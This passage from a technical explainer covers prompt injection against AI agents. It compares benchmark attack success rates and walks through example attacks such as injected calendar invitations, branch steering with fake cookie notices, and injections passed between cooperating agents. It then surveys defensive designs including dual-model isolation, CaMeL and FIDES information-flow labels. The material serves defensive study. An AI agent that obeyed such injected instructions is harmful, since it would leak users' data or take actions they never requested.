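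These figures come from Agent Red Teaming (ART), a Gray Swan benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents. Expert attackers wrote the attacks in a public competition, and Gray Swan picked the ones that worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* credits a Gray Swan benchmark, but VentureBeat wrongly listed the 4.7% as a coding result. The coding table in the Opus 4.5 card gives 0.3% at one attempt and 10.0% at 200.

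The Opus 4.5 card describes two charts from ART, one covering only indirect injections and the other adding direct attacks by the user and jailbreaks. The three figures almost certainly belong to the combined chart. On indirect attacks alone, the Opus 4.6 card gives Opus 4.5 a rate of 16.5% at 100 attempts. Gray Swan had corrected some grading in the meantime, which may account for part of the difference from 63.0%. But anyone who quotes 63% as the chance that a stranger's document will hijack Opus 4.5 is probably quoting a number that includes attacks by the user. The chart, which Willison reproduced from Anthropic's launch announcement, is titled "Susceptibility to prompt-injection style attacks", so it is easy to miss that direct attacks are included. It gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro 12.5%, 60.7% and 92.0% at the same numbers of attempts.

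The reported figures fall below the formula because 4.7% is an average over cases of very different difficulty. Suppose that 63% of the cases can be broken, with a 7.5% chance per attempt, and that the other 37% never can:

| Attempts | Every case at 4.7% | 63% of cases at 7.5%, the rest at zero | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 34% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 63.0% |

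The mixed model fits almost exactly. Three figures can't prove that the cases divide this way, and other mixtures would fit too. But the fit suggests that by 100 attempts the attacker had broken most of the cases those attacks could break, and that more attempts of the same kind would add little. The remaining 37% may still be vulnerable to a new kind of attack.

The Opus 5 computer-use result is a more extreme case. The rate of 0.54% corresponds to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time. At a rate of 0.54%, the formula predicts that 200 attempts per scenario would break 66% of the scenarios, but the attacker broke only one of the 14 (7.1%).

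When difficulty varies in this way and attempts within each case are independent, the formula overestimates the chance of success. An attacker who learns from each failure can still succeed more often than the formula predicts. A developer who knows only the single-attempt rate should treat the formula as a rough warning and look for a rate measured over as many attempts as an attacker could realistically make.

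### The Gray Swan benchmark and the other laboratories

Anthropic stopped reporting ART in mid-2026 because its models had come close to a perfect score. ART's replacement, Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, is the closest thing to a common test. It grew out of a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in a paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and government institutes in Britain and the United States. Competitors tried to make agents leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or make unintended payments. To build the benchmark, Gray Swan removed duplicate attacks and kept those that worked on many of the target models.

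Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 used 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. By September, Gray Swan had extended the set to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The scenarios cover coding, tool use and computer use, but not browsers.

| Model | Developer | Attack set | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | July | 2.0% |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | July | 2.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | July | 5.5% |
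| Muse Spark | Meta | July | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | July | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | July | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | July | 43.9% |
| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | September | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | September | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | September | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | September | 9.2% |

A single injection attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 in July and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6. Against most of the other developers' models in the September set, injections succeeded between 24% and 53% of the time within 15 attempts.

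These figures come from Anthropic's documents, but Gray Swan ran the September tests, and the set-up doesn't obviously favour Claude. Gray Swan tested Claude without defences specific to injection, while the other models ran on their public services, which may include such defences. The choice of attacks is a larger problem. People wrote some of them for the models targeted in the competition, so those models tend to do worse. Anthropic flagged Gemini 3.1 Pro for this reason in July and dropped all the targeted models from the comparison in September.

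Opus 5's rate rose from 2.0% to 4.8% between the two sets. The attacks had changed, and so had the set-up, because a classifier could now route requests to Opus 4.8. Comparing models' figures from the same month is therefore safer than comparing one model's July figure with another's September figure.

A model can also score well on this benchmark but worse on another test. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, a sister model to Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, it reported that the model had the best result so far on an external Gray Swan benchmark. But in the browser test without safeguards, 29.7% of attacks succeeded against Mythos 5, compared with 5.9% against the earlier Mythos Preview. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, criticises the card for giving declines in injection resistance little prominence under a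 reassuring headline.

Other laboratories have published much less about their own tests. VentureBeat compared what the four largest American developers had disclosed by the end of spring 2026:

| Developer | Surface | Attacker | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.8 | Tool use, coding, computer use, browser | Shade, professional red-teamers, ART attacks | Attack success rates, several at more than one number of attempts |
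| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Connectors | Known attacks | Robustness score of 0.963 |
| Google, Gemini 3 | None stated | None stated | Increased resistance, without a number |
| Meta, LlamaFirewall | AgentDojo tasks | AgentDojo's attacks | Success falls from 17.6% to 1.75% |

Higher scores are better on OpenAI's measure. If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, 3.7% of known attacks succeeded, compared with 0.2% for the previous model, which scored 0.998. The attackers' success rate would then have risen about eighteenfold. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI didn't present the change as a regression.

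Meta's figures are for a pair of add-on filters, one of them a newer version of PromptGuard, not for one of its models. An attack search beat the earlier PromptGuard in most AgentDojo scenarios (see the previous section), so a low attack success rate on the benchmark's own attacks is weak evidence that the filters are secure.

Anthropic's 31.5% comes from the hardest published test, so none of these numbers can be ranked against it. Comparing them would make Anthropic's model look the weakest, while Gray Swan's shared benchmark suggests the opposite. VentureBeat sensibly advises buyers to ask each vendor for a rate on the surface they will use, with and without safeguards, and to treat the surface as untested if the vendor has no rate for it.

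### Has Opus 5 solved browser injection?

In Anthropic's July card, red-teamers' attacks succeeded on 3.7% of attempts against Opus 5, compared with 31.5% against Opus 4.8. With auto mode on, none succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presented this as a possible end to the biggest security flaw in AI agents, but made clear that the zero success rate depends on auto mode.

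There is a reasonable case for optimism. The environments were new to the model, professionals wrote the attacks, and a program checked whether each attack worked. In auto mode, probes check what comes in and a classifier checks what the agent is about to do, so an attacker has to get past both layers as well as the model.

However, the zero is better evidence for auto mode than for Opus 5. Mythos 5 also had no successful attacks with auto mode on, although the attacker broke 71 of the 129 scenarios without safeguards. Opus 4.8 with auto mode failed in one scenario. Without safeguards, Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5, with a rate of 0.93%. The relevant result for developers who use Opus 5 without auto mode is that ten attempts were enough to break 11 of the 129 scenarios.

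The attacks were also old. According to Anthropic's September card, red-teamers first developed them against Opus 4.7, which came out before Opus 4.8 and before auto mode was used in this test. The 129 scenarios therefore measure whether attacks found on an older model still work, not what a skilled person could do after a week of practice on Opus 5 with auto mode on. Anthropic ran a live contest of that kind for Opus 4.8 in May, in which experts attacked several unnamed models for prizes, but the one for Opus 5 was still being set up when the July card appeared.

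Anthropic would answer that its other tests are harsher than real life, because an attacker in those tests can practise on the exact scenarios and make many attempts. Real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts may get them detected. This argument is good for attacks on one company's private system, but weaker for attacks on a browser product that anyone can buy and practise on.

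Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, writes that preventing injection is "impossible in the general case" but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A reader of the blog objected that the paper cited for the impossibility concerns jailbreaks, and that a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The objection is fair as to whether impossibility has been proven, but the fall from 31.5% to 3.7% still supports Schneier's point that developers are getting better at blocking specific cases.

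The July result shows that Anthropic's browser products now block a set of professional attacks that used to work well. This is real progress, but it doesn't mean the problem is solved. Opus 4.8 had also looked nearly invulnerable in a browser until Anthropic hired people to write new attacks, and the same could happen to Opus 5.

### What zero successes can establish

A test with no successes still leaves room for a rate above zero. Suppose the true rate is *p* and a test makes *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing no success is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

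(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996), rounded. For 129 browser scenarios, the bound is about 2.3%. If the true rate were just below that, about one new scenario in 43 could still be broken within ten attempts. Counting all 1,290 attempts would give a bound of 0.23%, but ten attempts on the same page with the same task are not independent, so the 2.3% bound is safer.

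The bound covers only bad luck in sampling and assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test. That assumption failed badly for Opus 4.5. In November 2025, Shade broke none of the computer-use scenarios when the model was thinking. The percentages in these tests imply 14 scenarios, for which the exact bound is about 19%. Three months later, the stronger version of Shade broke 78.6% of them, or 11 of 14, on the same model.

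The same reasoning applies to a public challenge in 2026, in which Fernando Irarrázaval gave an email assistant some secrets and invited strangers to extract them by email. According to *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026), nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts. The challenge cost $500 in model use, and Google suspended the assistant's account because of the volume of mail. The assistant ran on Opus 4.6, not Opus 5, and its instructions forbade it to reveal credentials, run commands or send out data in response to anything in an email.

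If the attempts were independent, the bound would be 0.05% per email. At that rate, an attacker who sent 1,400 emails would have an even chance of at least one success. The uncertainty is larger than this bound suggests, because the 2,000 people averaged only three attempts each and so had little opportunity to refine an attack. The same model, Opus 4.6, failed in 11 of 14 computer-use scenarios against a trained attacker with 200 attempts.

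Willison takes the challenge as a sign that AI laboratories' training has made injections much harder, which matches the email assistant's record and the trend in Gray Swan's benchmark. He still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed where 6,000 attempts failed.

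## Which system designs keep untrusted text from choosing actions?

Some injections still succeed against the best models of 2026, so a developer has to consider what a successful one can do. Several designs separate reading untrusted text from choosing the next tool call, so that an injection can't add a call even if a model follows it.

In June 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues described six designs based on one principle. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action that harms the system or its surroundings. The principle also covers the agent's answers, because an answer can contain a link that leaks data or text that misleads another agent. Willison advises developers to assume that an attacker whose text reaches a model controls everything the model does next.

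The designs below are ordered by how much freedom they give the agent, from least to most, except for context minimisation, which comes last because it guards against text in the user's own message.

### Action selector

The model reads the user's request and picks an entry from a list of actions a developer wrote in advance. Ordinary software carries out the action and shows the user the result without returning it to the model. A furniture shop's chatbot could use this design to send a customer a link to her last order or to the page for changing her password. The payroll tool with a query template works much the same way.

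If a chatbot only picks actions from a fixed list and never reads documents, an attack can reach it only through the user's request. If a customer pastes in text from a hostile web page, the model may pick the wrong action, but this does little harm if every action on the list is safe for her to run. The chatbot can't tell her whether the returns policy covers a scratched table, because it would have to read the policy. Developers must also foresee each action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues judge that, for an assistant that searches and sorts files, this requirement removes most of the benefit of using a language model.

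### Plan-then-execute

Here the model may read the results of its tool calls, but only after committing to a list of calls. Suppose a user writes, "Send today's schedule to my boss John Doe." From this request alone, the model makes a plan:

1. `calendar.read(today)`
2. `email.write(____, "john.doe@company.com")`

The software reads the calendar, the model fills the blank with the day's schedule, and the software sends the email.

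Suppose a stranger has sent the user a calendar invitation that contains an injection. When the model reads it, the plan already contains the boss's address and the software won't run a third call, so the email goes only to the boss. But the model writes the body after reading the invitation, so the stranger can change a meeting time or add a request to approve a payment, which the boss would receive from the user's own account.

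The address is safe only because the plan fixed it. Some versions fix the tools but not their arguments, which protects much less. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a file assistant commits to using only the commands for finding and moving files. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

A fixed list of tool calls also can't handle "Accept the invitation if I'm free, and otherwise suggest another time", because the right second call depends on what the calendar contains.

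### Map-reduce

A user asks an assistant to find this month's invoices among her files and email them to the accounting department. If one model reads all the files and then sends the email, a single malicious file can contain instructions for it to collect other documents and send them to an attacker.

To find invoices, for example, the map-reduce design gives each file to a separate copy of the model, which has no tools and may answer only "yes" or "no". Software collects the files marked "yes", and another model writes and sends an email.

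A hostile file can now change only its own answer. It can't pass a sentence to the model that sends the email, because the software accepts only "yes" or "no". An attacker could get the same "yes" by submitting a file that looks like an invoice, so the accounting department may still receive a fake invoice and pay it.

This protection would disappear if the model that sends the email opened the files. That model needs only a neutral identifier for each file, and software can attach the files. Even file names are risky, because an attacker may have written them. The last step can also work without a model, as in RobustRAG's majority vote.

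The design can't decide which of two contracts has the better wording, because no copy of the model reads both. Allowing longer answers would make it more flexible but less safe. For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest reducing untrusted documentation to a strict list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison doubts this is short enough, because a name could spell out a harmful command. There are about 10⁵⁴ possible 30-character names made of letters, digits and underscores, compared with two possible values for a yes-or-no answer.

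### The dual-model design

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a more general form of this separation. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model without tools reads that text instead. A controller, which is ordinary software, stores each piece of untrusted text under a name such as `$VAR1` and passes only the name to the privileged model.

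The request for the schedule would run as follows.

1. The controller passes the user's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for today's calendar and names the result `$VAR1`.
3. The controller reads the calendar, stores the text and reports that `$VAR1` is ready.
4. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to turn `$VAR1` into a short schedule.
5. The controller replaces the name with the calendar text, runs the quarantined model and stores its answer as `$VAR2`.
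6. The privileged model asks to email `$VAR2` to John Doe.
7. The controller puts the stored text into the email and sends it.

The injection in the invitation reaches only the quarantined model, which can't call tools. The privileged model sends `$VAR2` without reading its contents.

In this design, the privileged model chooses each step after the previous one finishes, instead of following a fixed plan. It can also receive an answer from the quarantined model if software can check that the answer belongs to a fixed set. For example, it could ask whether the user is free, then accept an invitation if the answer is "yes" or suggest another time if it is "no". But it couldn't carry out "Do what Julia asks in her email", because it would have to read the email to know which tools to use.

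An attacker can still alter the contents of the variables, so the boss can receive a false schedule. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of agent defences, finds that an injection against a dual-model agent with a fixed plan cannot add tool calls and can only make an answer wrong. But a wrong answer can leak a secret. In one of the paper's examples, the quarantined model copies the user's private notes into a reply, which the plan then sends.

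A variable can also hold the recipient. If the user asks to send a file to the address in a stranger's document, the quarantined model extracts the address and the privileged model passes it on without seeing it. An attacker who wrote the document can therefore choose where the file goes. The next section covers labels on variables, which counter this weakness.

Displaying a variable to the user can leak data. To prevent leaks like EchoLeak's, Willison would allow links and images only from approved addresses. Even then, the quarantined model's output might persuade the user to copy a block of encoded text and paste it into an attacker's website.

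Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

### Code-then-execute

Instead of choosing steps one at a time, the privileged model can write a complete program before any untrusted text arrives. For the schedule, it might write:

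`schedule = calendar.read(today)`
`body = quarantined_model("make a short list", schedule)`
`email.write(body, "john.doe@company.com")`

Google DeepMind's CaMeL is the best-known system that keeps untrusted text from choosing actions. Willison explains that it turns the user's request into steps in a Python-like language and checks the data going into and out of each step. Software called an interpreter runs these steps as written, even if the data they read, such as a calendar entry, contains other instructions.

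A program can include loops and conditions, so it can handle "Tell my regular collaborators that I'm on holiday next week" even when the number of collaborators isn't known in advance. But it can't make a judgement that its author didn't foresee. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' database example, an agent of this kind can run a query and plot the result, but it can't look at the result and try another query if the first didn't answer the question.

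The body of the boss's email is as exposed as before. Conditions also let a stranger whose text affects them influence which branch of the program runs. The stranger can choose only among branches the model has already written, but one of those may be harmful in the wrong circumstances.

### Context minimisation

All the designs described so far trust the user's request, which may contain text pasted from a hostile page or come from a dishonest customer. Context minimisation removes the request from the model's input after the model has used it. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to grant a large discount. The model first turns the message into a database query for current offers. The software then deletes the message, and the model writes its reply from the query's results alone.

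The chatbot can list current offers this way, but can't adapt its reply to anything in the message that the query left out. An attacker can still influence the query, so a chatbot that answers questions from medicine leaflets might fail to retrieve the warnings about who shouldn't take a drug. The results must also be free of the attacker's text. If the model summarises a patient's symptoms for a doctor, the summary can still contain an injection, so a stricter version removes the summary as well before the model presents the doctor's answer.

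### How much work can a restricted agent do?

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider it "unlikely that general-purpose agents can provide meaningful and reliable safety guarantees" while agents and their defences rely on current language models. They recommend building agents for particular applications and combining several of these designs.

The main objection is that such agents are much less useful. McKerchar of the security firm Sophos writes in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that pilot projects fail when companies restrict agents so much that they become ineffective. He argues that the abilities people want push an agent towards meeting all three of Willison's conditions for data theft.

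In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, a position paper led by NVIDIA researchers, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) explain where fixed plans fail. An agent asked to plot last week's sales may find that the billing service has moved to a new address. A useful agent would read the updated documentation and change its plan, but one with a fixed plan repeats the failed call. A programmer could add a branch for that error, but not for every possible error. In debugging, each test result determines what to try next, so nobody can write the full plan in advance.

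If a share *r* of tasks requires a new plan after the agent reads something, an agent with a fixed plan can complete at most 1 − *r* of all tasks. In AgentDojo, 6 of the 97 user tasks need replanning, so the limit is 94% and the benchmark barely tests this weakness.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which every task needs replanning. It has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, and 560 security cases. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first, so an agent that ignores all outside instructions will fail. The table shows four designs that restrict what the agent may do. Among them, Tool Filter has the model choose its tools at the start and disables the rest. Progent adjusts the agent's permissions as it works, and DRIFT starts with a plan but lets a model approve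 changes to it.

| Design | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Attack success, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.2% | 1.7% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |

The task figures come from runs without an attack. CaMeL's zeros are largely due to the choice of tasks, since *r* is 1 here, and don't show how well it would handle ordinary work. DRIFT performed best of the four, but several of its developers also built the benchmark. The benchmark used fixed attacks, which Li and colleagues acknowledge are weak against the latest models, so the low attack success rates are little evidence of how the systems would withstand a determined attacker.

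Nobody has measured *r* for real office work, and it probably varies widely between jobs. Sending a schedule needs no replanning, while fixing a crashing program nearly always does. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that an email and calendar assistant will very rarely need to let strangers' text determine which actions it takes or in what order, so a flexible enough plan would lose little usefulness.

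Some of the work of operating a computer through its screen is more predictable than it looks, even though the task seems to need constant replanning. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that writes a whole program before seeing the screen. While the program runs, a quarantined model describes the screen, another check answers a yes-or-no question about the description, and the program uses the answer to pick a branch. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

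On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the isolated version was tested on 109 tasks that an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without isolation. It solved 62 (57%) in at least one of five attempts and 31 (28%) with a single attempt, which is closer to what a user would experience. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, and a variant that called the planner again at every step used 29.6 times as many.

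In the same experiments, Foerster and colleagues exploited the program's branches, an attack they call branch steering. They placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The program already contained a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and opened the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped the attack with simple banners but not with interactive ones. A second model couldn't reliably detect fake notices without also blocking ordinary work.

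Xiang and colleagues accept that an agent which changes its plan can't have a complete formal guarantee of security. They would let a model judge proposed changes, but show it only a structured description of each change, without the web page or error message that prompted the change. They aim to make easy attacks fail and attacks that take more effort rarer. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes a related compromise, in which one agent explores untrusted material and passes short hints to another that can act. Limiting the hints' length improves security but makes them less useful. The design reduced attack success in three benchmarks while keeping much of the original agent's usefulness, but it also has no formal guarantee.

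The two positions agree that no security guarantee should be expected for an agent that can do anything, but they differ over how much protection to give up for flexibility. A fixed plan is better for the schedule, but a coding agent needs some way to replan, and its developer should assume that an attacker will sometimes influence the new plan.

### Agents that give each other instructions

Many systems now divide a job among several agents, and protecting each agent separately isn't enough. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed this with three agents that each ran CaMeL without any data rules. A user asked the first agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. That agent got the data from a database agent, had a quarantined model summarise it, and passed the summary to a messaging agent.

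The database contained an injection. It didn't affect the first two agents' programs, because their planners never received it. But the first agent put the summary into the text of its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole request as coming from its user. That planner wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. Willison had warned in 2023 against passing one model's output to another in this way.

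Like a parameterised query, each request between agents has separate fields for instructions and data. The interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool result out of the instruction field, and the receiving agent's planner sees only the names of the data items.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, using 949 security cases per model. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate fields. Most of the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate without CaMeL was 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. The attacks were fixed, so an adaptive attacker might exploit the gap between agents more often.

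The test also gave more encouraging results on how much isolation reduces task completion. On 112 industrial maintenance and data tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate fields lowered the rate for those two by less than one further point. To get these results, the researchers had to describe the exact format of every tool's output, because a planner that never sees the output can't work out the format as it goes.

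### Products in 2026

McKerchar wrote in 2026 that no mainstream coding agent, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, had adopted the dual-model design or CaMeL. Developers can still build agents with parts of these designs. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced that the company's toolkit for building agents, Agent Framework, now included a system called FIDES. According to Microsoft's documentation, FIDES includes a quarantined model without tools and a store of variables that can keep untrusted text from the main model. Developers have to switch FIDES on. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends simpler measures, such as keeping untrusted text out of developer messages and using structured outputs to limit what passes between steps.

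Google adopted part of the idea for Chrome's browsing agent. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which can veto each action before it runs. The critic receives a description of the proposed action but no unfiltered web content, so text on a page can't reach it directly. In August, Berschadski (2026) still listed the critic among Chrome's main protections in *Future Mode Part 2*.

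Chrome's main planner reads web pages, so the agent can adapt to what it finds, but an injection can also influence which action the planner proposes. The protection then depends on the critic, which is also a language model, recognising harmful proposals.

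## How can data labels decide whether a tool call may proceed?

Chrome's critic is a language model, so it can misjudge a harmful proposal. Another kind of check depends only on where text came from, not on what it means. If an email assistant has read a stranger's message, ordinary software can stop it from sending anything until a person agrees, even if the message looks harmless. To do this, the software labels each piece of data with who may have written it and who may read it. It stores these labels outside the model, where planted text can't change them.

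### Labels and the rule for combining them

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and uses them to restrict where the data may go. The classical version comes from Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. *SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that keep data from one request to the next, summarises the idea as giving every value a security class and letting information flow only where the ordering of the classes permits. A confidentiality label limits who may read the data, and an integrity label records how much to trust it.

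The rules for integrity go back to a 1977 report by Biba, and Narisetty and colleagues restate them for agents. A program that reads data below its integrity level drops to that level, and a program may not change anything above its level. For example, an email assistant starts at the user's level. When it reads a stranger's email, it drops to the stranger's level, because the stranger may be influencing it. From then on it can't authorise a payment, because that would change something above its level.

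Labels also have to cover anything the agent makes from other data. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol (A, B and C) may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dana (B, C and D) may read another. For simplicity, assume that each document's permitted readers are also its possible writers. If an agent summarises both documents, their labels combine as follows.

| | First document | Second document | Summary of both |
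|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted readers | {A, B, C} | {B, C, D} | {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C} |
| Possible writers | {A, B, C} | {B, C, D} | {A, B, C} ∪ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C, D} |

The permitted readers combine as they do for summaries in Liu's memory systems. The label lists all four writers, because any of them could have planted something in the summary. Combining more data can remove permitted readers and add possible writers, but not the reverse, so the label never becomes less strict.

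Many systems use simpler labels, such as trusted or untrusted and public or secret. These labels form a lattice, which here means that for any two labels there is a least strict label that is at least as strict as both. This is called their join, written ⊔. For example,

(trusted, secret) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, secret).

The left side describes an agent that has read a private file and a stranger's email. Anything the agent writes afterwards gets the label on the right. This label matches two of Willison's three conditions for data theft, and software can remove the third by blocking an agent with this label from posting in public. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post about building such labels into products, applies this rule to GitHub's server, which Willison uses as an example of a single server that meets all three conditions. Under the rule, an agent that works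 only on public repositories, or only on private ones, can finish without interruption.

Labels can also prevent a leak when nobody is attacking. In another of Microsoft's examples, Alex asks an assistant to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see those figures yet. Once the assistant has read both, the permitted readers of anything it writes are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the software won't send a reply to Marco automatically. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the software could send the reply.

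This cautious rule also blocks a reply to Marco that doesn't mention sales. The software can't determine which email influenced the model's words, so it treats the reply as influenced by both.

### How FIDES checks a tool call

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft in 2025, is designed to keep this caution from blocking ordinary work. A reference monitor, a small program outside the model, checks every tool call against a policy and decides whether the call may proceed.

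1. The system message and the user's request enter the conversation with the label "trusted, public".
2. A tool returns a result with a label, either for the whole result or for each field. In an email, for instance, the time of arrival could be trusted and the body untrusted.
3. FIDES compares each field's label with that of the conversation so far. If adding the field would make the conversation's label stricter, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. It shows the other fields in full.
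4. The model requests a tool call. The request takes the label of everything in the model's input, but an argument passed as a variable keeps its own label.
5. The reference monitor compares these labels with the tool's policy, and the software runs the call or refuses it.
6. The new result takes the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and any data the tool read.

FIDES takes its variables from Willison's dual-model design, but uses them to hide only data that would restrict later calls. The planner can open a variable if it has to, and the conversation then takes on that variable's label. Costa and colleagues mention a less strict alternative, in which software finds the messages that influenced the model's response, generates the response again from those alone, and uses only their labels.

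FIDES has two basic policies:

- Consequential actions: the software permits a call with consequences, such as a payment, only if the decision to make it and all of its arguments are trusted.
- Permitted readers: if a call sends data to a set of people *R*, and *S* is the set of people who may read that data, the software permits the call only if *R* ⊆ *S*.

The policy on readers alone doesn't prevent an injection from making the agent send a message, but the message can contain only information that the recipients may already read. The policy on consequential actions alone lets a user share a secret with an outsider if the decision is free of untrusted influence, which is assumed to mean that the user wanted to share it. Security researchers call this robust declassification. Requiring both policies gives the strongest protection, but the user then can't tell Bob the revenue forecast even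 if she wants to.

Policies can also set different rules for different arguments of a call. This helps when a stranger's document supplies the recipient's address, a case the dual-model design handles poorly. FIDES labels the variable that holds this address "untrusted". If a policy requires a trusted recipient but allows untrusted text in the message, the software will refuse to send anything to that address.

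### Three planners and three emails

Suppose a user asks for a summary of her three latest emails to be sent to her manager. Costa and colleagues trace a nearly identical task through different planners. Their rule for this example allows untrusted text to appear in the message but not to influence the decision to send it.

| Planner | Steps | What the planner has read before sending | Decision |
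|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Read the emails, then send a summary | The emails | Blocked |
| With variables | Store the emails in a variable, open it, then send a summary | The emails | Blocked |
| With variables and a quarantined model | Store the emails, have the quarantined model put a summary in another variable, then send that variable | The request and the variables' names | Permitted |

The basic planner reads the emails as soon as the tool returns them, so its next decision is untrusted even if all three emails are harmless. The planner with variables could forward the emails unread, using only the variable's name. To summarise them, it would have to open the variable. With a quarantined model, the planner can choose all the calls without seeing any text written by a stranger.

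As in any dual-model design, an attacker can still alter the summary. A policy requiring a trusted message would prevent this, but it would also block every summary of a stranger's email.

### Why a yes-or-no answer may be acceptable

Sometimes the planner has to learn something from the emails before it can choose the next call. Costa and colleagues give the example of checking three emails for a meeting request and adding the meeting to the calendar if there is one. FIDES can have the quarantined model answer "true" or "false" to whether the emails contain a request, and the planner opens only this answer. If it is "true", the planner has the quarantined model extract the meeting details into another variable and passes that variable to the calendar.

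The answer "true" is technically untrusted because it was derived from a stranger's email, but unlike free text, it has no room for an instruction that the planner might follow. Costa and colleagues therefore add an answer's type to its label, so that a policy can accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer but reject untrusted free text. Constrained decoding, which restricts the tokens a model may produce, ensures that the answer has the stated type. An answer chosen from *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits of information, which is 1 bit for yes or no and about 1.6 bits for three options.

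This limit applies to each answer separately, so several answers together can reveal more. Fourteen yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2¹⁴ = 16,384 values, enough to identify any four-digit door code. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a paper on privacy leaks from agents, points to older research that measures how much a system reveals, not only whether it reveals anything. A developer could use the same idea to cap the number of such answers in a session.

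A single bit can also do a lot of damage if it decides whether to pay a fraudster's invoice. Accepting the answer is reasonable when neither outcome helps an attacker much. In the calendar example, the attacker could add a false appointment, which is a nuisance but easy to delete.

Costa and colleagues use this difference to classify tasks. A task is data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response solve it whatever the data contain. It is data-dependent if at least two possible states of the data require different calls or responses.

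Sending the summary is data-independent, because the planner can make the same calls and pass the same variables whatever the emails contain. Adding a meeting only if someone has requested one is data-dependent. The researchers classify 20 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks as data-dependent, 16 of them in the banking and Slack environments. The previous section's count of six tasks that need replanning is lower, probably because a program with branches can handle many data-dependent tasks without a new plan.

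### What the guarantee covers

FIDES can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take two states of the data, *d*₁ and *d*₂, that look the same to an outside observer and differ only in their secrets. Let *g* be the combined effect on the data of the tool calls the agent made. Explicit secrecy holds if, for every such pair,

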